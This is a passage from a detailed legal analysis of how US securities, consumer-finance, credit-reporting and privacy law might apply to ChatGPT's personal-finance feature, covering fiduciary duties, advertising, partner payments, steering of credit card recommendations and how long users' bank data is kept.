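The ban on other advice is stricter. Until the 2024 changes, a firm could advise up to 14 clients a year by other means, but now it can advise none. Its staff may fix technical problems and explain how the algorithm works, but they may not change the advice or expand on it. OpenAI's finance professionals could grade test answers, but OpenAI would no longer qualify if one of them phoned a user to discuss selling shares. The planned sessions with Intuit's tax experts should not disqualify OpenAI if the experts work for Intuit and talk only about tax.

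When SEC examiners reviewed firms that claimed the exemption, they found that nearly half were ineligible and some had no interactive website at all. As of June 2023, 261 advisers relied exclusively on the exemption. Together they managed about $1.09 billion of the $114 trillion that all SEC-registered advisers managed.

OpenAI might prefer to put the finance feature into a subsidiary and register only the subsidiary. This would work only if the two companies were separate in practice. SEC examiners found that affiliates of some internet advisers were acting as unregistered advisers because they shared operations with the registered firm. A subsidiary that used OpenAI's model, staff and chat window would invite the same objection.

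### Knowing the client

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides the fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, and applies both to robo-advisers. The duty of care requires an adviser to an ordinary investor to make a reasonable inquiry into the person's financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. Broader advice requires more information. A comprehensive plan, for example, generally also requires information about income, investments, debts, marital status, tax status and insurance.

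Linked accounts give ChatGPT much of this, but they don't show how a user would react to a large loss, what a spouse owns, or what is in an account the user chose not to link. The subscriber in the earlier example has a brokerage account that holds mostly their employer's shares. Advising them to sell most of those shares may be sound, but an adviser would first want to know what tax the sale would trigger, when the subscriber needs the money, and what they own elsewhere.

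The SEC generally lets advisers rely on what clients tell them, and does not blame an adviser if a client misleads them. A user who links only one of three accounts has not misled anyone, so ChatGPT would probably have to ask about the others.

In February 2017, SEC staff examined how software collects such facts in guidance on robo-advisers. The full text appears in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection of documents from the law firm Morgan Lewis. The SEC staff found that some robo-advisers relied mainly or entirely on an online questionnaire, and that some built a portfolio from only a client's age, income and goals. Some questionnaires gave clients no room to explain an answer, and the adviser's staff might have no way to ask about it.

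The staff suggested that firms check whether their questions were clear and drew out enough information, and whether they had a way to deal with inconsistent answers. The software could alert clients when their answers seemed to conflict and prompt them to reconsider, or flag the conflict for the firm to follow up. Like the 1987 release, this guidance is staff opinion, not law.

A chatbot is better suited to this than a form because it can ask what a client meant and, with linked accounts, check answers against the data. If a user claims to have no debts but a linked card carries a $9,000 balance, ChatGPT could point this out. It could also question a user who plans to leave their money invested for 20 years but mentions a house deposit due in the spring.

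A language model is less consistent than a questionnaire, which asks every client the same questions. The model may answer one user immediately and question the next at length. To meet the duty reliably, OpenAI would have to make ChatGPT collect certain facts before recommending any security, which would make it slower and more like the forms it improves on.

The 2017 guidance also covers clients who choose a different portfolio from the one the software recommends. The staff suggested telling them why another portfolio might suit their goals better, for example in a pop-up box. ChatGPT could do this in conversation, but the warning would protect users only if ChatGPT kept to its view of the risk when they pushed back.

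### Sound advice, and for how long

An adviser must reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest, and must investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. The SEC has punished advisers who recommended securities without looking into them. OpenAI would at least need to have ChatGPT check a fund's current fees and holdings before naming it, instead of relying on what the model learned in training.

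Always recommending the cheapest index fund would not be enough, because the SEC expects an adviser to analyze many factors besides cost. Risky products need closer scrutiny. The SEC's examples include leveraged and inverse exchange-traded funds, which are designed to multiply or reverse the return of an index. It says these may not suit an ordinary investor without a specific short-term trading goal, and that an adviser who recommends them would have to monitor them daily.

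The duty of care includes seeking the best execution of trades when the adviser chooses the broker. This part hardly matters here because ChatGPT cannot place trades.

How much monitoring OpenAI would owe its users depends on its arrangement with them. An adviser who sells a single financial plan for a single fee is unlikely to have to monitor the client afterwards, while one who charges a regular fee based on the size of the portfolio has to monitor much more. A ChatGPT subscription falls between these, because users pay every month and their accounts sync automatically, but the price does not depend on their investments. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with users how often ChatGPT reviews a portfolio, if it explained the limit clearly and they consented.

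Automatic syncing could still enlarge the duty. An adviser in an ongoing relationship may have to ask new questions when it is aware of a change such as retirement or divorce. A human adviser usually hears about such changes from the client, while OpenAI would already hold data showing, for example, that a user's salary stopped arriving in March. OpenAI could argue that it is not "aware" of data no one has read, but that would be awkward for a company that promotes linked accounts as a way to get more complete guidance.

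OpenAI could violate one of the Act's main antifraud provisions through negligence, even if it meant no harm. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients cannot sue for damages under the Act, although they can ask a court to cancel the advisory contract and return what they paid. For a ChatGPT subscriber, that might be a few months' fees. The SEC would do most of the enforcing, and a user who wanted compensation for a bad investment would have to rely mainly on other laws.

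### Conflicts of interest

Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser may not put its own interests ahead of the client's. It must remove any conflict that could bias its advice, or disclose the conflict specifically enough for the client to give informed consent. Telling clients that the firm "may" have a conflict is not enough if the conflict already exists. An adviser may not give advice that is against the client's interest, even with full disclosure and consent.

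OpenAI would have to deal with conflicts of interest from its advertising and planned partnerships. It would also have a conflict when users ask whether to buy shares in Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, or in the owner of a competing chatbot. The SEC counts interests that might influence an adviser unconsciously, so these conflicts would matter even if OpenAI never trained ChatGPT to favour anyone. The closest equivalent in a language model is an unintended bias from training, which OpenAI could find only by testing.

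The duty might also reach beyond securities. The SEC considers it to cover the whole relationship between adviser and client, and has brought cases over misconduct that did not specifically involve securities. A paid placement for a credit card could therefore create a problem under the Advisers Act if ChatGPT recommended the card to someone whose portfolio it also advised on.

Clients can consent to a conflict of interest by continuing to use a service, but an adviser cannot rely on that consent if it should have known that the client did not understand the conflict. OpenAI would be unusually exposed to this problem because it has its users' conversations with ChatGPT. If a fund company was paying OpenAI and a user thanked ChatGPT for advice that they believed no advertiser was paying for, the transcript would be evidence that the disclosure had not made the conflict clear. The SEC expects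 a firm to remove or reduce conflicts that are too complicated to explain to ordinary investors.

Registered advisers make many of these disclosures in two documents, a detailed brochure and a short relationship summary for retail investors. They must deliver both by the time the client signs up. Portfolio ThinkTank, for example, states in its *Form CRS Relationship Summary* (2024) that it has no affiliation with any broker and gives advice only through its websites. Another algorithmic adviser, which serves credit union members, describes the role of its algorithms in its *Customer Relationship Summary* (2025).

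OpenAI would have to make the same disclosures before ChatGPT gave a user any investment advice. The 2017 guidance adds disclosures specific to software, such as the algorithm's assumptions and limits, how much humans oversee it, and how it uses the client's information. The staff also warned robo-advisers not to imply that they were providing a comprehensive plan if they ignored the client's taxes or debts.

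### Testing, records and advertising

Every registered adviser must have written compliance policies, review them each year and appoint a competent chief compliance officer. For robo-advisers, the 2017 guidance suggests policies on testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards, and checking that it performs as the firm has described. It also suggests telling clients about changes to the code that could materially affect their portfolios.

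When software converts a fixed set of answers into one of a limited number of portfolios, the firm can test a large part of what clients might enter. But people can phrase a question to ChatGPT in countless ways, and it may answer the same question differently on different days. OpenAI would have to test large samples of realistic conversations, decide what error rate it could accept, and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. It has already had finance professionals grade ChatGPT's answers, but a compliance program would make that a permanent process. OpenAI would also need new measurements to detect changes in ChatGPT's advice before it could tell clients about them. For example, an update meant to improve ChatGPT's writing could shift how much it recommends putting into shares.

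If OpenAI were a registered adviser, SEC rules would require it to keep written communications about its recommendations and advice, generally for five years. Almost everything ChatGPT tells a user is already in writing, so OpenAI would have a fuller record than an adviser who mostly talks to clients in person. But ChatGPT's users can delete their financial memories, and OpenAI could not let them erase its only copy of the advice and the facts behind it. It would have to explain to users that deleting something from view does not remove it from the compliance archive.

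The SEC's marketing rule prohibits registered advisers from making untrue statements of material fact in advertisements. Advisers must also be able to produce evidence for what they advertise, as Thomson Reuters points out in an article on misleading AI claims. OpenAI's launch page included a sample household spending plan whose promised savings did not follow from the limits it proposed. A similar mistake in a sample portfolio could violate the rule.

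### What the SEC has punished

Five settled cases show how the SEC has applied these duties to automated advisers. The SEC (2018) announced its first two, against Wealthfront and Hedgeable, on the same day. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes a much larger case against the brokerage group Charles Schwab. The SEC (2024) then charged Delphia and Global Predictions with "AI washing", which means making false claims about their use of AI. None of the firms admitted or denied the findings.

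| Adviser | Main conduct the SEC found | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | Promised to monitor all client accounts for a type of trade that can cancel a tax benefit, but did not | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable, 2018 | Compared its performance with competitors' using less than 4% of its client accounts, which had above-average returns | $80,000 |
| Schwab, 2022 | Did not tell clients that the cash in their portfolios would reduce their returns under most market conditions | $187 million |
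| Delphia, 2024 | Claimed to use clients' data in AI that predicted which companies would succeed, but had not built it | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | Falsely claimed to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and to offer a tax service | $175,000 |

All five cases concern what the firms told clients or failed to tell them. None depended on whether a particular recommendation was good, so they give OpenAI little guidance on how many poor answers the SEC would tolerate. They show that a promise about software has to hold for every client. Wealthfront sold investments at a loss to lower clients' tax bills, which works less well if the client buys the same investment back too soon. Such repurchases, called wash sales, occurred in at least 31% of enrolled accounts over more than three years.

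The Schwab case is the closest parallel to ChatGPT's free plan. The law firm note *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (Cleary Gottlieb, 2022) explains that Schwab charged no advisory fee but required clients to hold set amounts of cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference in interest. The SEC's enforcement director said that the amount of cash depended on "how much money the company wanted to make". In the settlement, Schwab repaid about $52 million in profits and interest and paid a $135 million penalty. If OpenAI gave free investment advice and a fund company paid to appear in it, the SEC would have a precedent for treating that payment as a hidden cost to the user.

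The SEC also faulted Global Predictions for its contract, which let the company change its terms without advance notice. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First-Ever Enforcement Actions for “AI Washing”* (2024) reports that the company told clients about some important changes in a mass email that did not identify the changes or let clients refuse them. The SEC found that this violated the company's fiduciary duty. OpenAI would therefore have to update its terms for advisory clients more carefully than consumer technology companies usually do. The law firm Davis Polk (2024) noted that Global Predictions had also shown hypothetical performance to a mass audience instead of limiting it to investors for whom it was relevant.

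In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics for brokers and registered advisers that used algorithms or similar technology to guide investors' behaviour. Firms would have had to identify any conflict in which the technology put their interests ahead of the investor's, and then eliminate it or neutralize its effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. A registered OpenAI might have had to prove that advertising and partnerships had no effect on ChatGPT's investment answers.

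The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it would publish a new one if it decided to return to the subject. Advisers can therefore still handle many conflicts through disclosure and consent, as long as their advice is in the client's best interest.

### An AI adviser that did register

Global Predictions is also the best available comparison with OpenAI. It remained a registered adviser after the settlement and runs PortfolioPilot, a website whose software analyses users' investments and recommends changes. As with the finance feature, users make any changes themselves. The company says on the site that US law requires registration for personalized investment advice. This omits the exemptions, but it is notable because PortfolioPilot's service is so similar to ChatGPT's portfolio advice.

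The main difference is that PortfolioPilot's free plan includes no investment advice, according to TrueAdvisor's *Global Predictions INC*, a profile on an adviser directory. Advice starts with the Gold plan, at $29 a month, and the most expensive plan costs $149 a month. Limiting advice to paid plans avoids the question of whether free users are clients. OpenAI could do the same with specific advice on securities, though it would then have to stop ChatGPT from giving such advice in any free conversation.

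Registration also makes past misconduct easier to find. Another profile, *Global Predictions Inc*, summarizes the firm's regulatory disclosures, including the 2024 censure and penalty. OpenAI has no comparable filing where users could look up who is responsible for ChatGPT's investment advice and whether the SEC has disciplined them.

Global Predictions, the company behind PortfolioPilot, is a registered adviser with a fiduciary duty, but its description of its product is closer to OpenAI's than that legal status suggests. PortfolioPilot promises to act in clients' best interest at all times, as a fiduciary must. But in its disclosures, it calls the product an aid to the "self-directed investor" and explains that the "financial advisor" in some of its marketing is the reader. OpenAI could make much the same case that ChatGPT is a tool.

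## Which rules cover advice on budgets, debts and credit cards, and who pays for it?

Most questions people ask ChatGPT about money don't involve securities, so the Advisers Act does not apply to them. The main federal statute for advice on budgets, debts and savings accounts is the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010. It requires no licence and creates no general duty to act in the customer's best interest, but it bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. It probably covers the finance feature, although no agency or court has ruled on this. Its ban on abusive practices matters most when someone other than the user pays for a recommendation.

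### Is OpenAI a covered person?

The 2010 Act applies to a "covered person", meaning a company that offers a consumer financial product or service. Under the U.S. Code, these services include financial advice to consumers "on individual financial matters", such as help with debt. The service must be mainly for personal, family or household use, as the finance feature is.

Unlike the one in the Advisers Act, this definition does not mention compensation, so it does not matter whether advertising revenue counts as payment for advice. People on the Free plan and people who pay $200 a month are both consumers under the Act.

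OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that it is a publisher under the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 than under the Advisers Act. In *Lowe*, the Supreme Court had to infer the distinction between personalized and published advice from the history of the Advisers Act. The 2010 law makes the distinction explicit by limiting its exclusion for publishers to recommendations "not tailored to the individual needs of a particular consumer". A savings plan built on one user's salary and card transactions is tailored in this way.

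The definition excludes securities advice from firms that the SEC regulates, but an investment adviser counts as regulated only if it has registered. While OpenAI remains unregistered, the 2010 Act seems to cover even its answers about funds and shares. If OpenAI registered with the SEC, the Act would still cover its advice on budgets and debts, but not its securities advice.

Handling financial data is a separate activity on the list, so OpenAI would not settle the matter by repeating its argument that ChatGPT is a tool and gives no advice. A regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations describes this activity as "processing, storing, aggregating, or transmitting financial or banking data", whether alone or alongside another product. The Finances dashboard does most of this before the user asks anything. The CFPB added the wording in November 2024 with its open banking rule, so the wording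 may not outlast that rule. However, the statute already lists financial data processing in more general terms.

Two exclusions probably do not protect ChatGPT's finance feature. The first covers companies that only transmit or store electronic data. A company loses it by selecting or modifying the content, and ChatGPT categorizes transactions and writes about them. The second, in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on authorities of the Bureau; preservation of authorities*, protects sellers of nonfinancial goods and services, except to the extent that they offer a consumer financial service. So the CFPB has no authority over ChatGPT's help with code or cooking, but offering that help does not exempt the finance feature.

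Even if all these arguments failed, OpenAI might be a "service provider", which the Act defines as anyone who provides a material service to a covered person in connection with a consumer financial product. Intuit's Credit Karma shows card and loan offers through an app inside ChatGPT. If Credit Karma is a covered person, OpenAI may be its service provider. The ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices applies to service providers too.

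### Three kinds of forbidden practice

The ban on unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices is in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts*. The U.S. Code's *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024) sets out what the CFPB must show before it calls something unfair or abusive. Congress did not define deception, so lawyers take its elements from the FTC's long practice, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2021) lists three of them.

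| Practice | What an enforcer must show |
|---|---|
| Unfair | The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it |
| Deceptive | A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers, their interpretation is reasonable, and the point is material |
| Abusive, by interference | The practice materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition |
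| Abusive, by taking advantage | The company takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act in those interests |

The unfairness standard is a poor fit for an occasional bad answer. For example, ChatGPT might tell someone with little spare cash to automate a $500 transfer to savings, which then overdraws the account. The feature is read-only, so the user set up the transfer and could have checked the balance first. OpenAI would say the injury was avoidable and the feature helps many more people than it hurts. The user could answer that they trusted the figure because ChatGPT had read the account. An enforcer would have a better case if OpenAI did nothing after learning that ChatGPT regularly overestimated how much users could save.

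An enforcer can prove deception without showing bad intent or injury. The case is strongest against what OpenAI tells people about the product. For example, OpenAI promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that were false, an enforcer could easily argue that the promise misled people, that they reasonably believed it, and that it mattered to them. A mistake in an answer is harder to challenge as deceptive, because OpenAI warns users that AI can make mistakes.

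### When users rely on ChatGPT to act for them

Reasonable reliance is the test in the table closest to fiduciary duty, but it is less strict. It bars a company from exploiting a consumer who reasonably trusts the company to act in their interest.

The CFPB's 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* gives the fullest official explanation of when people can reasonably rely on a company. It describes two ways this can happen. The company may tell people that it will act in their best interest, or it may take on the role of helping them choose among providers. The CFPB thought that people in the second case should be able to rely on the company to help them without manipulating them.

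As an example of the first kind, the CFPB cited its 2021 complaint against SettleIT, a debt-settlement company. The CFPB alleged that SettleIT told customers it would work only in their interests, then prioritized settling debts owed to its affiliated lenders. OpenAI has made no such promise about financial advice, and it tells users that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary. However, OpenAI states in its advertising principles that it prioritizes "user trust and user experience over revenue". An enforcer could quote that, but it is a vague basis for a claim about a particular credit card.

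The second kind of reliance fits ChatGPT better. A user who has shown ChatGPT their debts and spending and asks which card to get is using it to choose a provider. OpenAI's disclaimers matter less here because the reliance comes from what ChatGPT does, not from a promise. OpenAI would reply that no reasonable person treats a chatbot as their agent, especially after reading that it isn't one.

Reliance counts only if the company also takes unreasonable advantage of it. The CFPB read "advantage" broadly, to include revenue, market share and even reputation. But if ChatGPT recommends a mediocre card by mistake and OpenAI gains nothing, it is hard to see what advantage OpenAI has taken. The advantage is easier to see if the card's issuer pays OpenAI. In the CFPB's view, enforcers then do not have to prove that anyone suffered a substantial injury, although they would have to for an unfairness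 claim.

A court would not have to accept any of this. The CFPB issued a policy on using its power over abusive practices in 2020, rescinded it in 2021, published the broad reading in 2023 and withdrew that in 2025. The statute did not change, so a judge would probably start with its words and the few decided cases.

### Who would enforce the ban

The CFPB can still investigate companies, sue them and write rules under the 2010 Act. But on 12 May 2025 it said in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that it was reducing enforcement "to only those areas statutorily required", partly because its work overlaps with that of the FTC, the Justice Department and the states. No statute requires the CFPB to bring a case about a chatbot's budgeting advice. Two months later, Congress cut by almost half the maximum the CFPB can draw each year from the Federal Reserve, its main source of money.

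The same notice withdrew the 2023 statement on abusive practices. The National Consumer Law Center counted 67 withdrawn documents, and NCLC (2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use them in court. Guidance never bound judges, and they can still adopt its arguments if they find them persuasive. However, the CFPB has said it will not enforce or rely on the withdrawn documents while it reviews them, and that it may reissue some.

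By April 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was writing of the "dismantling" of the CFPB. The committee's *Warren Presses Musk Ahead of X Money Launch* (2026) is about a different product, Elon Musk's payment service, and Warren is one of the CFPB's strongest defenders. But the CFPB's own notice supports her main point, that new financial products from technology companies now face less federal scrutiny. OpenAI should not assume this will last. The CFPB generally has three years to sue after discovering a violation, so a future director could bring a case over what ChatGPT does today.

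State attorneys general can also sue under the federal Act. In 2022 the CFPB read this power very broadly, but it later dropped that interpretation. According to Reg Report's *CFPB rescinds interpretive rule on states’ enforcement of CFPA* (2025), the CFPB now argues that limits on its own enforcement authority also bind the states. This would not help OpenAI much, because the limit most relevant to a technology company is the exclusion for nonfinancial sellers, which does not protect a financial service.

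The FTC does not need to show that OpenAI is a covered person. But the FTC Act has no separate ban on abusive practices, so the FTC could not bring a case on reasonable reliance alone. It would have to show that a hidden payment misled people or caused them an injury they could not avoid.

New York has partly filled this gap. Its FAIR Business Practices Act, which took effect in February 2026, extends the state's general ban on deceptive business practices to unfair and abusive ones. It defines "abusive" much as federal law does. The act applies to businesses generally, so New York would not have to prove that ChatGPT is a financial product. Only the attorney general can enforce the new bans, but consumers can still sue over deception. The state's financial regulator, DFS, has also issued a request for information.

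### Advertising in a financial conversation

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. Plus and Pro carry no ads, so hardly anyone could have seen one in a conversation that drew on linked accounts until the finance feature reached the Free and Go plans in October.

By then OpenAI had relaxed its rules on financial advertising. At launch, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics", such as health, mental health and politics. In April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations that contain financial advice. In May it began admitting financial brands more widely, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*.

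OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, lets approved US advertisers promote credit cards, personal loans, mortgages, deposit accounts, brokerages and financial planning, among other products. OpenAI approves advertisers case by case and may ask for proof of a licence. It does not accept ads for debt settlement, debt assistance or credit repair.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* noted in August that OpenAI had not updated its February statement to match its newer rules. A user who reads the statement could reasonably take "regulated topics" to include financial advice. OpenAI could respond that the statement's examples did not include finance, but an outdated promise on a company's website is a familiar basis for a deception claim. OpenAI could easily correct the statement.

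Search Engine Journal also reported on a study by the marketing software company SE Ranking, which gave ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in July. About 26% of the answers came with an ad. This figure is only a rough guide to how often someone shopping for a credit card might see an ad, because the prompts did not come from people's private conversations and SE Ranking sells ad tracking.

OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations that reveal "serious financial hardship". Hardship is easy to recognize when a user writes that they are about to lose their home, but harder when they ask only how to pay off three cards and the sign of trouble is repeated overdrafts in their linked accounts. To keep ads out of the second conversation, the advertising system would have to look at the bank data, which many users would prefer it not to do for any purpose.

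OpenAI has not stated clearly whether it already uses financial data to choose ads. Its page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the choice of ad can depend on the current conversation and, when ad personalization is on, on ChatGPT's personalized responses, past chats and memory. The page does not mention linked accounts or credit reports. But if ChatGPT answers "you owe $6,000 on your Visa card", that balance becomes part of the conversation. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes financial memories as a dedicated type used specifically to inform financial conversations. This suggests that they are not used for advertising but does not rule it out. Advertisers never see any of this data, and OpenAI gives them only totals such as views and clicks. The open banking rules may also limit the use of bank data for ads.

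Users can switch off personalization, though ads will still reflect the current conversation. Temporary chats have no ads, but ChatGPT cannot use linked accounts in them. People on the Free plan can also choose a version without ads, with fewer messages and features.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI switched from charging advertisers per thousand views to charging per click within ten weeks of its first ads. Charging per click gives OpenAI a financial stake in whether users respond to an ad, which charging per view does not. This is still quite different from a commission, because the advertiser pays even if the user looks at the credit card and leaves without applying.

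An ad below an answer is probably lawful if users can tell the two apart. OpenAI says that its ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot change the answers, and that ChatGPT cannot see an ad unless a user shares it. If this is accurate, card issuers cannot influence ChatGPT's advice by buying ads next to it.

### What partners pay

OpenAI (2025) disclosed one large payment from Intuit, under an agreement worth more than $100 million for the use of OpenAI's models. Its announcement of the partnership mentions no fee for sending customers to Intuit. eWeek's *Intuit Puts TurboTax Inside ChatGPT for $100M* reported that OpenAI had not disclosed a uniform fee structure for companies that offer apps inside ChatGPT. OpenAI has also not announced any referral fees from card issuers.

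Intuit's Credit Karma tells users that it is paid by the lenders whose personal loan offers it displays. Its app in ChatGPT is separate from the Finances dashboard and is open to logged-in Free, Plus and Pro users. According to Intuit, the app shows cards and loans that fit a member's financial profile and that they are more likely to get. So lenders already pay for some of the offers that Credit Karma can show people in ChatGPT, even if OpenAI receives none of that money.

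Experian has its own card-shopping app in ChatGPT, separate from the credit report connection. Lazarony (2026) explains in *New Experian ChatGPT App Helps Shoppers Compare Credit Cards* that the app compares only cards from Experian's partner network. The offers inside ChatGPT do not reflect the user's credit profile, so people must go to Experian's website for matched offers.

Someone who asks ChatGPT for the best credit card could therefore get an answer from the model, Credit Karma or Experian, with an ad underneath. Each of these has different commercial interests behind it. A user who knows that the ads are paid for may wrongly conclude that everything above them is neutral. OpenAI requires advertisers that pass customers on to another company to disclose this prominently before collecting personal information, but this rule doesn't cover ChatGPT's own recommendations.

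### The withdrawn guidance on steering

The CFPB addressed this kind of arrangement on 29 February 2024 in Circular 2024-01, *Preferencing and steering practices by digital intermediaries*. It concluded that comparison-shopping tools and lead generators can break the law by favouring products that bring them "financial or other benefits". Lead generators are companies that find potential customers and sell their details or direct them to a lender.

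According to the central passage quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB press release and circular cite abusive steering practices* (2024), operators of comparison tools can commit an abusive practice if they "distort the shopping experience" by steering people to products because of what the operator is paid. Lead generators can do so by sending people to one company instead of another for the same reason. The argument is based on reasonable reliance, since people use a comparison tool because they expect it to compare products. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Digital Marketers About ‘Abusive’ Steering Practices* (2024), a law firm summary, noted that operators might themselves be covered persons.

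The circular covered all digital comparison-shopping tools that recommend or compare consumer financial products (Federal Register, 2024), so a company could not have avoided it by replacing a ranked list with a chatbot. "Other benefits" might also include a valuable business relationship, so OpenAI could have had a problem if ChatGPT favoured Credit Karma's offers because Intuit is a large customer, even without referral fees.

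The CFPB withdrew the circular, along with other documents, in May 2025 and no longer enforces it. The circular explained how the CFPB read the 2010 Act and did not create a new offence. The Act still prohibits taking unreasonable advantage of consumers' reliance, so a state attorney general could make the same argument without the CFPB's support.

The FTC reached a similar result under its own law in 2020, before the circular. It alleged that LendEDU, a website comparing student loans and other financial products, sold positions in its rankings while telling readers that compensation did not affect the rankings. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. The case depended on a false claim of neutrality. OpenAI makes a similar claim about advertising, and would face the same risk if payments began to influence ChatGPT's answers.

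### A credit card, from question to application

Different rules would apply at each step of the card application that OpenAI described at launch. Suppose a user on the Free plan has linked a card with a $6,000 balance at 22% interest and connected an Experian credit report. The user asks which new card to get.

| Step | Possible in ChatGPT now? | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reads the credit report | Yes | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
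| ChatGPT recommends a card | Yes | Consumer Financial Protection Act, FTC Act, New York's FAIR Act |
| The user sees approval odds | In part, through Credit Karma | Fair Credit Reporting Act, bans on deception |
| The user applies in the chat | Not yet | State broker licensing, Truth in Lending Act, Equal Credit Opportunity Act |

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company needs a permissible purpose to obtain someone's credit report. The consumer's written instructions are one such purpose, and the form users complete with Experian seems designed to provide them. Those instructions do not permit every use of the report, and OpenAI would need a separate legal ground to choose ads based on it. The Act allows credit data in marketing mainly when a lender makes a firm offer of credit to people who meet set criteria. The CFPB withdrew a 2022 opinion on permissible purposes along with the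 steering circular, but the requirement still applies because it is in the statute.

OpenAI might become a consumer reporting agency, like Experian, if it sold card issuers summaries of users' credit histories. A company can become one by regularly assembling credit information for a fee in order to supply reports on consumers to others. It must then follow procedures to keep its reports accurate and must investigate disputes. OpenAI does not become a consumer reporting agency by showing users their own reports, and it refers anyone who finds an error to Experian.

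Suppose ChatGPT is choosing between two cards to recommend. One lets the user transfer the $6,000 for a 3% fee and charges no interest for 15 months. Paying $412 a month would clear the debt in that time, at a cost of $180. The other card offers generous rewards but no balance transfer, so the debt would continue to accrue interest at 22%. The same monthly payment would then take about 17 months to clear it and cost roughly $1,040 in interest. The transfer card is better for this user unless the other card's rewards are worth more than $860 over that period.

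If ChatGPT recommends the rewards card by mistake, the user probably has no claim under the 2010 Act. If it recommends the card because the issuer pays OpenAI, this is the steering that the CFPB described in 2024. Deception would be harder to prove if every statement about the card were true, unless the user believed that the advice was independent. The abusiveness test does not require a false statement, so an enforcer could argue under it that the user showed ChatGPT the $6,000 debt, trusted it to take the debt into account, and paid about $860 more because OpenAI wanted the fee.

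A statement about approval odds is a factual claim that can be wrong. In 2022 the FTC accused Credit Karma of telling people they were "pre-approved" for cards when almost a third of those who applied were turned down. Some offers mentioned 90% odds. The company agreed to pay $3 million. The FTC objected partly because the lender's check of the credit report may lower a consumer's score even if the application fails. OpenAI's own soft inquiry doesn't lower the score, but an application that ChatGPT encouraged might.

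ChatGPT cannot yet open financial accounts. If it could, the Truth in Lending Act would require the card issuer to show its rates and fees with the application. Federal rules against credit discrimination also apply to businesses that regularly refer applicants to lenders, so measured bias in ChatGPT's recommendations could become a legal problem for OpenAI as well.

Many states require a licence to arrange loans for consumers. Credit Karma offers its loan services through a subsidiary that holds such licences, including one under the California Financing Law. If ChatGPT only opens Credit Karma's app and Credit Karma deals with the applicant, OpenAI has a good argument that it is not the broker. Intuit says its platform handles compliance for the app. OpenAI's argument would be weaker if ChatGPT collected the application and OpenAI earned a fee for each approved loan.

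Whether OpenAI needs a licence could also depend on the product. California's definition of a broker covers loans made by licensed finance lenders, which do not include banks. OpenAI might therefore need a licence there to arrange a personal loan from an online lender, but not to pass on an application for a bank's credit card.

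## What protects the bank data once OpenAI holds it?

OpenAI's terms set the most specific limits on what it can do with a user's bank data. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act probably applies too, although no agency or court has decided this. The Act requires companies to secure financial data and limits whom they can share it with, but it puts few limits on how they use the data themselves. State privacy laws cover part of that gap, but many do not apply where the federal Act does.

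### One payment in five places

Suppose a user pays a psychotherapist $140 by debit card from a checking account they share with their spouse. The bank records the date, the amount and the therapist's name. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act clearly covers the bank, which may share the record when the customer tells it to.

When the user links the account, Plaid collects the record and sends it to ChatGPT. OpenAI stores it as synced data, and the Finances dashboard counts it toward the month's spending. If the user asks why they spent more than usual, ChatGPT may mention the therapy, so the payment also appears in a conversation. If the user explains that the sessions will continue every week until summer, ChatGPT may save that as a financial memory.

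| Where the payment is | When it disappears | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | When the bank's own retention period ends | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act |
| Plaid | Within 30 days of disconnecting, except for data Plaid may or must keep by law | Probably the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act |
| Synced data and dashboard | Within 30 days of disconnecting | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act if OpenAI is a financial institution, otherwise state privacy law; FTC Act |
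| Conversation | Only after the user deletes it | The same |
| Financial memory | Only after the user deletes it | The same |

Disconnecting the account therefore leaves the last two copies in place. To remove the payment from ChatGPT, the user also has to delete the memory about the weekly sessions and every conversation that mentions the payment. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company removes deleted conversations and memories from its systems within 30 days, but it can keep them longer for legal, security or fraud-prevention reasons, for example if it receives a subpoena.

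A temporary chat avoids most of this. In a temporary chat, ChatGPT does not use linked accounts or memories, create new memories, or save the conversation to the user's history. It cannot use the linked accounts, so it cannot explain the month's spending unless the user types in the figures.

These terms have changed little since May, when OpenAI promised to delete synced data within 30 days. On its current help page, OpenAI adds that Plaid deletes its data for the connection on the same schedule, and that removing a single account starts the deletion. The 30-day limit also applies to Experian credit data after a user disconnects it. Users who have linked their bank to other apps through Plaid must manage those connections separately.

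### What the training setting covers

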